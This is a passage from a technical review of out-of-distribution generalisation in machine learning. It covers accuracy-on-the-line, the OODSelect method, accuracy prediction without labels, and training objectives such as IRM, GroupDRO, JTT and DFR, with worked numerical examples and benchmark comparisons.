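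The same pattern appeared when they used RL to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve polynomial equations. They limited the length of its reasoning during training and used mixed arithmetic as the OOD test. In-distribution performance peaked with a limit of 256 tokens, but OOD performance kept rising up to the largest limit, 4,096. The result held when every model could use 4,096 tokens at test time, so the difference came from training. With the short limits, rewards rose just as the responses suddenly shortened, and the model learned to answer with little visible working.

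A developer who chose the token limit by in-distribution score would have picked 256 and got a less general model. However, the evidence comes from one small language model and one pair of topics, and the researchers accept that some shortcuts may persist even with longer reasoning. Their result also differs from that of Tong and colleagues, who added computation only at test time.

### Fragile answers and new theorems

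Many researchers read the failures on reworded problems as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion in *OMEGA*, finding that in mathematics, models such as DeepSeek-R1 often rely on a narrow set of strategies and struggle with problems that need a new way of thinking.

The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have seen. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a version that a computer can check, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The training data could not have contained a proof, because nobody had found one before. The models may have built it from known techniques, but combining known steps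 correctly in a new situation is a large part of applying general rules.

Proving a theorem is a different kind of test from solving a reworded puzzle, though. A system needs to find a proof only once, and a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt from any number of failures. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours in September before solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A system that succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000 is almost certain to succeed at least once in 10,000 independent attempts, but it would score 0.1% on a test that allows one attempt per question.

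Repeated attempts alone cannot explain the proofs, because there are so many possible texts of that length that blind guessing would never produce a valid one. The models must have been far better than chance at choosing steps in unfamiliar problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents still had to turn the idea into a complete proof.

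The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible. A model can be capable of new and correct reasoning without using it reliably. GPT-4, for example, solved one version of the family puzzle and failed on another. On versions where the wrong answer was the most common, sampling many answers and taking the most common one would not have helped, but a checker could have found the rare right ones. Most everyday questions come without such a checker, so a model that can prove new theorems may still answer simple questions unreliably.

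## How generalisation to new distributions is measured

Researchers can summarise a model's results on new data in several ways, and their choice can affect which model looks most robust. The test data they use can also affect whether a shortcut is visible in the results.

### Four measures

- Average OOD accuracy is the share of correct answers on all the OOD test data.
- The ID–OOD gap is ID accuracy minus average OOD accuracy.
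- Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup of test data where the model does worst.
- Effective robustness is average OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy one would expect from the model's ID accuracy, judging by a set of ordinary models.

The table applies these measures to four invented models that diagnose a disease. Half the patients have it, so guessing would score 50%. The OOD data come from two new hospitals with equal numbers of patients.

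| Model | ID | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 (worst group) | Average OOD | Gap | Expected OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | 68% | 81% | 14 | 79.5% | +1.5 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 76% | 78% | 12 | 73.9% | +4.1 |
| C | 80% | 84% | 64% | 74% | 6 | 66.3% | +7.7 |
| D | 60% | 58% | 54% | 56% | 4 | 55.0% | +1.0 |

A different model scores best on each measure. Model A has the highest average OOD accuracy, B the highest worst-group accuracy, C the highest effective robustness, and D the smallest gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. A small gap is not a reason to use a model, because D is hardly better than guessing and a model that only guessed would have no gap.

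Someone choosing one model for both hospitals might pick A, while Hospital 2 should pick B. Neither should pick C, which is less accurate than A at both hospitals. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method improves OOD accuracy beyond what its effect on ID accuracy would predict.

Worst-group accuracy depends on the choice of groups, and it is noisy when groups are small. For a group of 100 patients, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of up to five percentage points.

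### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness depends on ID accuracy being a good predictor of OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that it often is a very precise one. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy. On many datasets the points lay close to a rising straight line.

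The lines are straightest after a probit transformation of both accuracies. This is the function Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages has to stop somewhere, whereas probit values have no upper limit. The pattern is then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

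The expected accuracies in the table above use a = 0.5 and b = 0. For model A, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, half of that is 0.822, and Φ(0.822) is 79.5%.

Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in OOD results that the line accounts for. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a newly collected version, and it was 0.996 for ImageNet and its newer version. For satellite images from later years, where the OOD score was accuracy in the worst region, R² was 0.984, so worst-group accuracy can also follow a line.

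Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same distribution moved it along the line but not off it. Theory does not predict this regularity. Bounds like that of Ben-David and colleagues limit how far OOD accuracy can fall, but allow any pattern within that limit.

In some datasets, in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy did not follow a single linear trend. In Camelyon17, where the OOD tissue images come from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. A model's effective robustness, which is its OOD accuracy relative to the line, therefore depends on which models are used to fit the line.

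A rising line on a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy seems to be evidence against harmful shortcuts. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in training (85% against 75%) but much less accurately in the test (10% against 75%). A model that follows colour on a randomly chosen share p of images and shape on the rest has an ID accuracy of 75 + 10p percent and an OOD accuracy of 75 − 65p percent. Each point of ID accuracy gained this way lowers OOD accuracy by 6.5 points, so such models would lie on a falling line.

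On most benchmarks, however, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers have often taken this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. The pattern also fits the DomainBed comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), in which carefully implemented ERM did as well as methods designed for OOD generalisation. Miller and colleagues wrote more cautiously that raising ID accuracy reliably raised OOD accuracy but might not be the only or the best way to do so.

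### Tests in which the shortcut still works

The argument from rising lines works only if the OOD data would penalise a model for using a shortcut. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks do not meet this requirement. It calls these benchmarks misspecified, meaning that they do not contain the kind of shift they are supposed to test.

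*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) requires that, in a well-specified test, the spurious correlation either reverses in the out-of-distribution data or becomes sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

In Colored MNIST, "sufficiently" means that colour becomes less reliable than shape on the test images. The line then falls, even if the correlation does not reverse. If colour were instead right on 80% of the test images, the mixed model's OOD accuracy would be 75 + 5p percent, so each extra point of ID accuracy would bring half a point of OOD accuracy. The models would lie on a rising line, although some of them ignore shape entirely.

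Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a dataset meets their conditions for being well-specified. They also audit leading OOD datasets and find that most still show it. Judging by the few well-specified datasets, it may help to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without any action by researchers.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Data from a second hospital would not reveal this if most of its patients with collapsed lungs had also received tubes. A suitable test would need many untreated patients, who are also the ones for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

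The proof does not work in reverse, so a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy (a falling line) does not show that a benchmark is well specified. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can be enough to make this correlation negative.

Whether a benchmark is "misspecified", like whether a correlation is "spurious", depends on the purpose. The criticism applies to using such a benchmark as evidence that a model or training method avoids shortcuts.

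### OODSelect

A benchmark on which out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises with in-distribution (ID) accuracy may still contain examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. The following invented results for three models show how an average can hide such examples.

| Test data | Weak model | Medium model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 80 OOD examples of a common type | 60% | 75% | 90% |
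| 20 OOD examples of a rare type | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| All 100 OOD examples | 58% | 68% | 78% |

In real data, nobody has marked the rare type. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore developed OODSelect, which searches for such examples using only the models' right and wrong answers:

1. Train a large number of varied models on the ID data. Record each model's ID accuracy and which OOD examples it gets right.
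2. Fix the number of examples to select, S, and give each OOD example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
3. Use gradient descent to find the weights that minimise

 corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models, after the probit transformation. The second is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S. In the fourth step, the correlation is measured again on the selected examples, using other models.

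The researchers trained up to 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the remaining 20% for the final result.

The table shows three of their datasets. In the chest X-ray dataset, models decide whether an image shows any abnormality; the training data come from four collections and the OOD data from a fifth. In Terra Incognita, models identify animals in photographs from a camera location absent from training. In PACS, models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons classify sketches. For each dataset, the table gives the largest reported selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

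| Dataset | OOD examples | Correlation, all examples | Selected examples | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The evidence is strongest for the chest X-rays, where a selection of 40,000 images had a correlation of −0.97. In PACS, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably produced the negative correlation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues advise against relying on selections as small and noisy as the one from PACS.

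Randomly chosen subsets kept a strong positive correlation, so a smaller test set does not by itself produce the effect. The researchers also selected the examples that the most models got wrong. The correlation on these was usually near zero, and they conclude that OODSelect does not merely find difficult examples. This control is weaker than it looks, because the correlation has to vanish if nearly every model fails on every selected example. Among the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, where results varied more, the correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for an OODSelect subset of the same size.

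### Whether the selection creates the effect

If a few strong models happen to fail on some images, a search through tens of thousands of examples will select those images, and the correlation will fall. The researchers guard against this mainly by using a separate set of models for the final test, since accidental mistakes by one model should not recur in others. For the chest X-rays, they also used different families of networks for the search and the final test. The negative correlation weakened but remained.

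They add that a subset with a negative correlation need not exist. OODSelect cannot change any model's answers, so it succeeds only if there are examples on which better ID models systematically do worse. The weak result for PACS supports this.

These answers rule out chance as the main explanation for the chest X-rays, but causes other than a shortcut, such as wrong labels, could have a similar effect. If an image of a healthy chest is labelled "abnormal", a model that judges it correctly is marked wrong, so better models, including new ones, would score worse on such images. The final test also reuses the selected images, so it does not show whether the pattern would appear in new patients.

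The size of a selection can also exaggerate the problem. In the invented example above, only 20 of the 100 examples are of the type on which stronger models do worse. Adding 13 typical examples of the common type gives a selection of 33 on which accuracy still falls slightly, from 53.9% for the weak model to 53.6% for the strong one. The correlation is almost exactly −1, although the strong model loses only 0.3 points and does better on 13 of the 33 examples.

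*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from the MIT laboratory LIDS, describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That figure is better read as the size of a group for which those models have lower average accuracy, rather than as the share of patients they would harm.

A shortcut explanation would be more convincing if we knew what the selected examples have in common. In the chest X-rays, one category of lung-lining conditions was somewhat more common among the selected images (68%) than among all OOD images (61%), while the share of images without any abnormality hardly differed. In Terra Incognita, the selection included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded images tended to show centred animals in daylight. Language models' descriptions of the other selections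 were too inconsistent to explain them.

Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference version of their paper that a positive correlation "can be an artifact" of pooling different examples, and the evidence therefore supports this claim. The preprint's stronger claim, that this is "often" the case, needs more evidence about the causes.

### Whether one OOD test predicts another

Developers can rarely test a model under every condition it will meet, so it would be useful if success on one OOD test predicted success on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether it does for natural language inference. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models of several sizes on one dataset and tested them on seven others throughout training.

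Scores on all the tests tend to rise as a model learns the task, which would make the tests look related even if they measured different abilities. To remove this common influence, the researchers predicted each OOD score from the ID score at the same point in training:

residual = OOD score − OOD score expected from the ID score

This applies the idea behind effective robustness to successive versions of one model instead of a collection of different models. If the residuals on two tests are positively correlated, a model that does better than expected on one test tends to do so on the other.

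Scores on different tests showed no general pattern of correlation. Scores on two tests could be strongly positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models did not give more consistent results. Absolute scores also varied widely. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset, averaged 86.0% on one new dataset, MNLI, but 49.7% on another, PAWS, where guessing would score 50%.

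Some of the inconsistency may be noise. Several models stayed close to chance on some tests, so their residuals there contain little information about generalisation. Successive versions of a model are also very similar, so a few training runs can produce strong correlations by accident. The study covered one task and used at most 128 training examples per run, and it is unclear whether the models had seen the tests in pretraining. Even so, its results do not support treating a single OOD score as a measure of general ability.

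### Predicting failure without OOD labels

A hospital that wants to use an existing model may have plenty of X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses for them. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from such unlabelled data. One method sets a confidence threshold on labelled ID data so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the predicted OOD accuracy. Another method measures how often models agree with each other on new data, because models that often agree also tend to be accurate there.

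*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models by their true accuracy, from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The last column counts the methods that scored above 0.7.

| OOD data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
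| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Objects against new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| New version of ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| Faces (CelebA), worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

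The methods work well on artificial corruptions but poorly in the last three rows, where spurious correlations are strong. In CelebA, nearly all the blond people in the training data are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. The models are then confident and agree with each other because they share a shortcut, rather than because they are right. Yu and colleagues found that most methods worked well on subgroups of PACS without such a correlation, which supports their explanation, though PACS is a different dataset.

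Better methods may help, but none can detect from unlabelled data a shift that changes only the labels.

In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) tried to predict OOD failure before it happened, without giving the predictor any OOD data. Monin trained small convolutional networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, as in Colored MNIST. In the training images, the colour of one corner pixel always matched the label, while the OOD images had no such pixel. The networks often did equally well on both sets at first and then began to fail on the OOD images. Monin defined the start of failure as the point where the two accuracies differed by more than five percentage points and stayed that far apart for most of the next 90 steps.

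The predictor was a logistic regression that used nine quantities from training, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the network's confidence. Its inputs were the current value of each quantity and its average, spread and trend over the last 100 steps. It predicted whether failure would begin within 200 steps. This was true of half of the test cases, so guessing would score 50%.

On new training runs of the same kind of network, the predictor was right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 61% to 63% when it used only the current values and 50% when it used only the number of training steps. In runs where no failure occurred, adding the recent history to the current values reduced the rate of false alarms from between 75% and 82% to about 3%.

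Monin then applied the predictor, without retraining it, to a fully connected network, where its accuracy fell to 58%. A version that used only measures of confidence and uncertainty scored 65%, almost the same as on the original type of network, while one that used only parameters and gradients scored 38%. Every run of the fully connected network eventually failed, so Monin could not measure false alarms.

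This early result covers only tiny networks and one perfect shortcut. Monin also excluded runs that failed too early to provide enough data, although those runs would need the earliest warnings. The predictor never received OOD data, but Monin needed labelled images without the coloured pixel to identify when the earlier runs had failed. A developer would therefore need at least one known shortcut to train such a predictor, and nobody has yet shown that a predictor trained on one shortcut works for another.

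## Training objectives that aim at invariance or the worst-off group

ERM ignores which environment or subgroup an example came from. Several families of training methods use this information, or a substitute for it, to keep a model from relying on a shortcut.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The model has two parts, a representation Φ that turns inputs into features and a classifier w that turns features into predictions. IRM minimises

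Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), on condition that w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. In other words, no environment may have a better classifier of its own for the same features.

Enforcing this condition means solving one optimisation problem inside another. The practical version uses a penalty instead. It multiplies the model's output f by a number w and measures how the loss changes around w = 1:

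Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²]

If rescaling the outputs would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty grows.

In a two-cue version of Colored MNIST with squared loss, shape, colour and label are each +1 or −1. If a model multiplies a cue of strength ρ by a to get its output, the slope is 2a(a − ρ), which is zero only if a equals ρ or if a is zero, in which case the model ignores its input. Shape's strength is 0.5 in both training environments, but colour's is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other.

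| Output | Slope, environment 1 | Slope, environment 2 | Total loss | Total penalty, before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.14 | −0.14 | 1.02 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |

Once λ exceeds about 12, the shape rule has the lower total. On the real images, IRM scored 66.9% in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ERM. IRM requires knowing which environment each training example came from, but not that colour is the problem.

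The penalty tests only the effect of multiplying all outputs by the same number, so a model can have zero penalty without meeting the original condition. Suppose shape were right 90% of the time. A model with output 0.625 × shape + 0.33 × colour would then have a slope of zero however reliable colour was. The model's average training loss would be 0.27, against 0.36 for the best shape rule, so it would score better on the practical objective. If colour reversed as in the test environment, the model's loss would rise to 0.76. Its predictions would still follow shape, but with the wrong confidence.

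Adding more environments would not rule out this model, because the problem is the weaker definition of invariance that the penalty uses. Kamath and colleagues prove that under the original definition, two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors in such two-cue problems.

### How many environments IRM needs

Even the original condition can fail with too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with unlimited data from each environment. For each label, the core features have the same distribution in every environment, while the averages of d spurious features vary between environments. When the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the core features if and only if there are more than d training environments.

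An example with two spurious features of equal variance shows why. For positive examples, let their averages be 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in the other, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 in both environments. The same weight on the sum is therefore best in both, so a classifier can use it to lower the loss while satisfying IRM's condition. In a new environment with averages of −2 and −1, the sum would predict the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would rule this out, because no combination of the two features has the same nonzero average in all three. Each environment adds one equation, and the weights on d features can satisfy up to d of them.

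Photographs may have thousands of spurious features, and few developers have data from thousands of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the invariance condition and make fewer training errors than the best predictor that uses only core features.

For nonlinear models, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a predictor that uses only core features near the training data and behaves like an ERM model everywhere else. Its invariance penalty in training is almost zero, but it is wrong on nearly every input from an environment that is far enough from the training data and reverses the spurious correlations. The construction is artificial, and the proof does not show that gradient descent would find it. The proof does show that a low penalty in training guarantees little about distant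 environments.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss of the group where the model does worst:

minimise over models: the largest L_g over all groups g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this to neural networks and formed a group for each combination of label and spurious feature. They built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, which gives four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so this group contributes about 1% of the ERM loss.

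GroupDRO gives each group a weight q_g and adjusts the weights gradually:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η L_g), where η is a step size.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers Σ q_g L_g.

The table shows the first two steps for invented losses, with η = 0.5. In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses from small batches.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
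|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 25% | 1.05 | 18.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 25% | 1.11 | 19.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.6 | 25% | 1.35 | 24.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 25% | 2.12 | 37.6% |

Large networks can defeat this method by memorising. If a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in all groups and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined GroupDRO with a strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping. Their results on Waterbirds give average accuracy on in-distribution test images, followed by worst-group accuracy:

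| Training | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3%, worst group 60.0% | 97.4%, worst group 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7%, worst group 21.3% | 96.6%, worst group 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8%, worst group 6.7% | 93.2%, worst group 86.0% |

The same restrictions make ERM much worse for the rare group. A network that can no longer fit every example will fit some poorly, and under ERM these are the rare ones, because they hardly affect the average loss. On the CelebA face dataset, GroupDRO and ERM both had 41.1% worst-group accuracy with standard training, but GroupDRO reached 88.3% with early stopping.

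The choice of groups matters as much as the objective. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimising the worst loss across environments leads to a solution that some fixed weighting of the environments could also produce. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, so no weighting of the two makes shape the better predictor. Grouping the images by label and colour instead makes shape the better rule for the worst-off group, because the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of the four groups, while the shape rule is right 75% of the time in all four. But someone must first identify colour as the shortcut and label every training image by colour.

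### Matching features across environments

Another family of methods aims to shrink the divergence term in the Ben-David bound by training a network so that its features have the same distribution in every environment. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) train the main network to produce features that stop a second network from identifying the environment. CORAL instead matches the averages and covariances of the features across environments. These methods require knowing which environment each example came from, but they can use unlabelled data from the target environment.

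Matching the distribution of features across environments can leave a shortcut in place. In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red in every environment, including the test environment, so the distribution of colour already matches and only the relation between colour and label changes.

Matching can also pair up the wrong classes. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with inputs on a line. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A rule that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right about every input. If the network adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input, both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly. The features then match perfectly, but every point has opposite labels in the source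 and the target. The source and target error rates of any classifier on these features add up to 1, so a classifier that is right about every source input is wrong about every target input. In the Ben-David bound, the divergence has fallen to 0, but the lowest total error λ has risen from 0 to 1.

A difference in label frequencies is enough to limit the accuracy of a classifier whose features are matched across source and target. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source where half the labels are 1 and a target where 90% are. If the features match, the classifier must predict 1 equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore predicts 1 for only half of the target, so its accuracy there cannot exceed 60% (the paper puts the limit at 20%, which is too low). *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general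 lower bound on the total error across source and target, which rises as the features match more closely.

One remedy is to match the features separately for each label. This would detect the colour shortcut, because colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other. But it can also discard a core feature. If one environment contained more sevens and fewer nines, the shapes of images with label 1 would differ between environments, even though the model should still use shape.

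### Methods that need few or no group labels

Labelling every training example with its group is expensive, and developers may not know the groups. Just train twice (JTT) automatically looks for examples where a shortcut fails. It trains a first model in the ordinary way, gives extra weight to the examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model on the reweighted data. If the first model relies on a shortcut, most of its mistakes are on examples where the shortcut fails.

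JTT depends heavily on the size of the extra weight. In Colored MNIST, a model that follows colour is wrong on 15% of the training images. If each of these images counts 5.7 times, colour no longer predicts the label, while shape is still right 75% of the time. If each counts 20 times, predicting the opposite of what colour suggests is right on 78% of the reweighted data, which gives the second model a new shortcut. Developers usually choose the weight using a validation set with group labels, so JTT still needs some group labels. It also cannot work if the training data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut, or if the first model has memorised them.

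Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps a trained network's features and retrains only the last layer on a small set with balanced groups. It assumes the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested this assumption by retraining the last layer on edited images in which the shortcuts no longer predicted the label. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on bird photographs rose from 66.5% to 95.7%. For a network trained from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts, it rose from 0% to only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. The second network had apparently never learned good features for telling cats from dogs.

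Diversification methods train several models that all fit the training data but disagree on unlabelled data, in the hope that one of them uses the core feature. A person or a few labelled test examples then decide which model to keep. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared two such methods. For two classes, D-BAT adds the loss

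−ln(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to class 1. If both are 0.9, the loss is 1.71; if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.20. The other method, DivDis, makes the models' predictions statistically independent instead of opposite.

Whether D-BAT or DivDis works depends on the unlabelled data. In a simple two-dimensional example, D-BAT finds the intended rule if the shortcut is wrong on all of these data, because the two rules then always disagree. If the shortcut is right on half of the data, D-BAT finds the shortcut's exact opposite, which disagrees with the shortcut more often than the intended rule does. DivDis succeeds in this second case and fails in the first. On real images, a poorly suited set of unlabelled data lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and using the second-best network architecture or pretraining method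 lowered it by up to 20. Training more than two models brought no meaningful gain. Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always pick the best of the trained models, so real results could be worse.

A small number of matched pairs can replace group labels. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the spurious feature, such as the same digit in red and in green. The pairs often amount to less than 3% of the training data. Each training step first updates the model to treat the two members of a pair more alike, then updates it to perform better on the task. If the model classifies too many pairs inconsistently, the method shrinks the second update. This can work even when the training data contains no counterexamples to the spurious correlation, but making the pairs requires knowing the spurious feature.

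Alavi compared several of these methods using the same pretrained network, ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.1% | 44.8% | 20.0% |
| JTT | Validation data | 80.6% | 49.8% | 71.2% |
| GroupDRO | Training data | 86.3% | 87.6% | 80.5% |
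| DFR | Validation data | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

DFR did best on all three datasets, although it used fewer group labels than GroupDRO. ERM scored 14 points higher on Waterbirds than it did with standard training in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, so any reported gain depends partly on how well researchers set up the baseline.

### DomainBed and the choice of a model

DomainBed directly tested how much the baseline matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM, GroupDRO, DANN and CORAL, on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. No specialised method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% and the others averaged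 between 65.5% and 67.2%.

ERM did so well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies, randomly augmented the training images and tuned the hyperparameters carefully. GroupDRO may also have been at a disadvantage because its groups were the environments rather than combinations of label and spurious feature. Relying on shortcuts does not lower test accuracy on most of these datasets, so the result does not show that the specialised methods fail on datasets where it does.

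Colored MNIST does penalise reliance on a shortcut, and the result there depended on how the researchers chose the settings. Each figure is an average over the three environments, each used in turn for testing.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
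| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) had a clear advantage only when the researchers chose its settings using test data, which a developer would not have. Validation examples from the training environments contain the same shortcut as the training data, so choosing settings with them favours ones that make IRM's penalty ineffective. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, because that choice also relies on an assumption about how the test data will differ.

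Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and chose settings using only data from the training environments. They describe the gains of specialised methods over ERM as marginal and note that no method was best everywhere. For instance, MBCD did best on kitchen videos with sound (64.9%, against 59.8% for ERM) but worst at diagnosing faults in motors (69.1%, against 69.9% for ERM).

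Their figures support a somewhat more favourable reading. In the ten main comparisons with several training environments, MOOSA, which gives the network extra tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, always had a higher average accuracy than ERM, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. JAT, which matches features with an adversarial network, also beat ERM every time, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. Eight of the ten comparisons use the same two video datasets, so they are not independent. On the motor data, the best method still scored only 78.2%, while a model trained on the target environment scored 99.9%.

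### Removing some shortcuts but not others

Real data usually contain several shortcuts. Alavi studied what happens when developers break only some of them with interventions. An intervention is an edit that changes a suspected shortcut but not the label, such as replacing the background of a photograph. An automatic check then accepts or rejects each edit.

In Alavi's simplified model, each cue contributes the log odds that it is right, as shape and colour did in Colored MNIST. An intervention that covers a shortcut sets its contribution to zero. Suppose the core feature is right 80% of the time in training (log odds 1.39), the background 85% (1.73) and a watermark 75% (1.10). The table shows the total evidence for the correct label when the core feature is right. The model is wrong where the total is negative.

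| Shortcuts covered | Both agree with label | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 0.75 | 2.02 | −1.45 |
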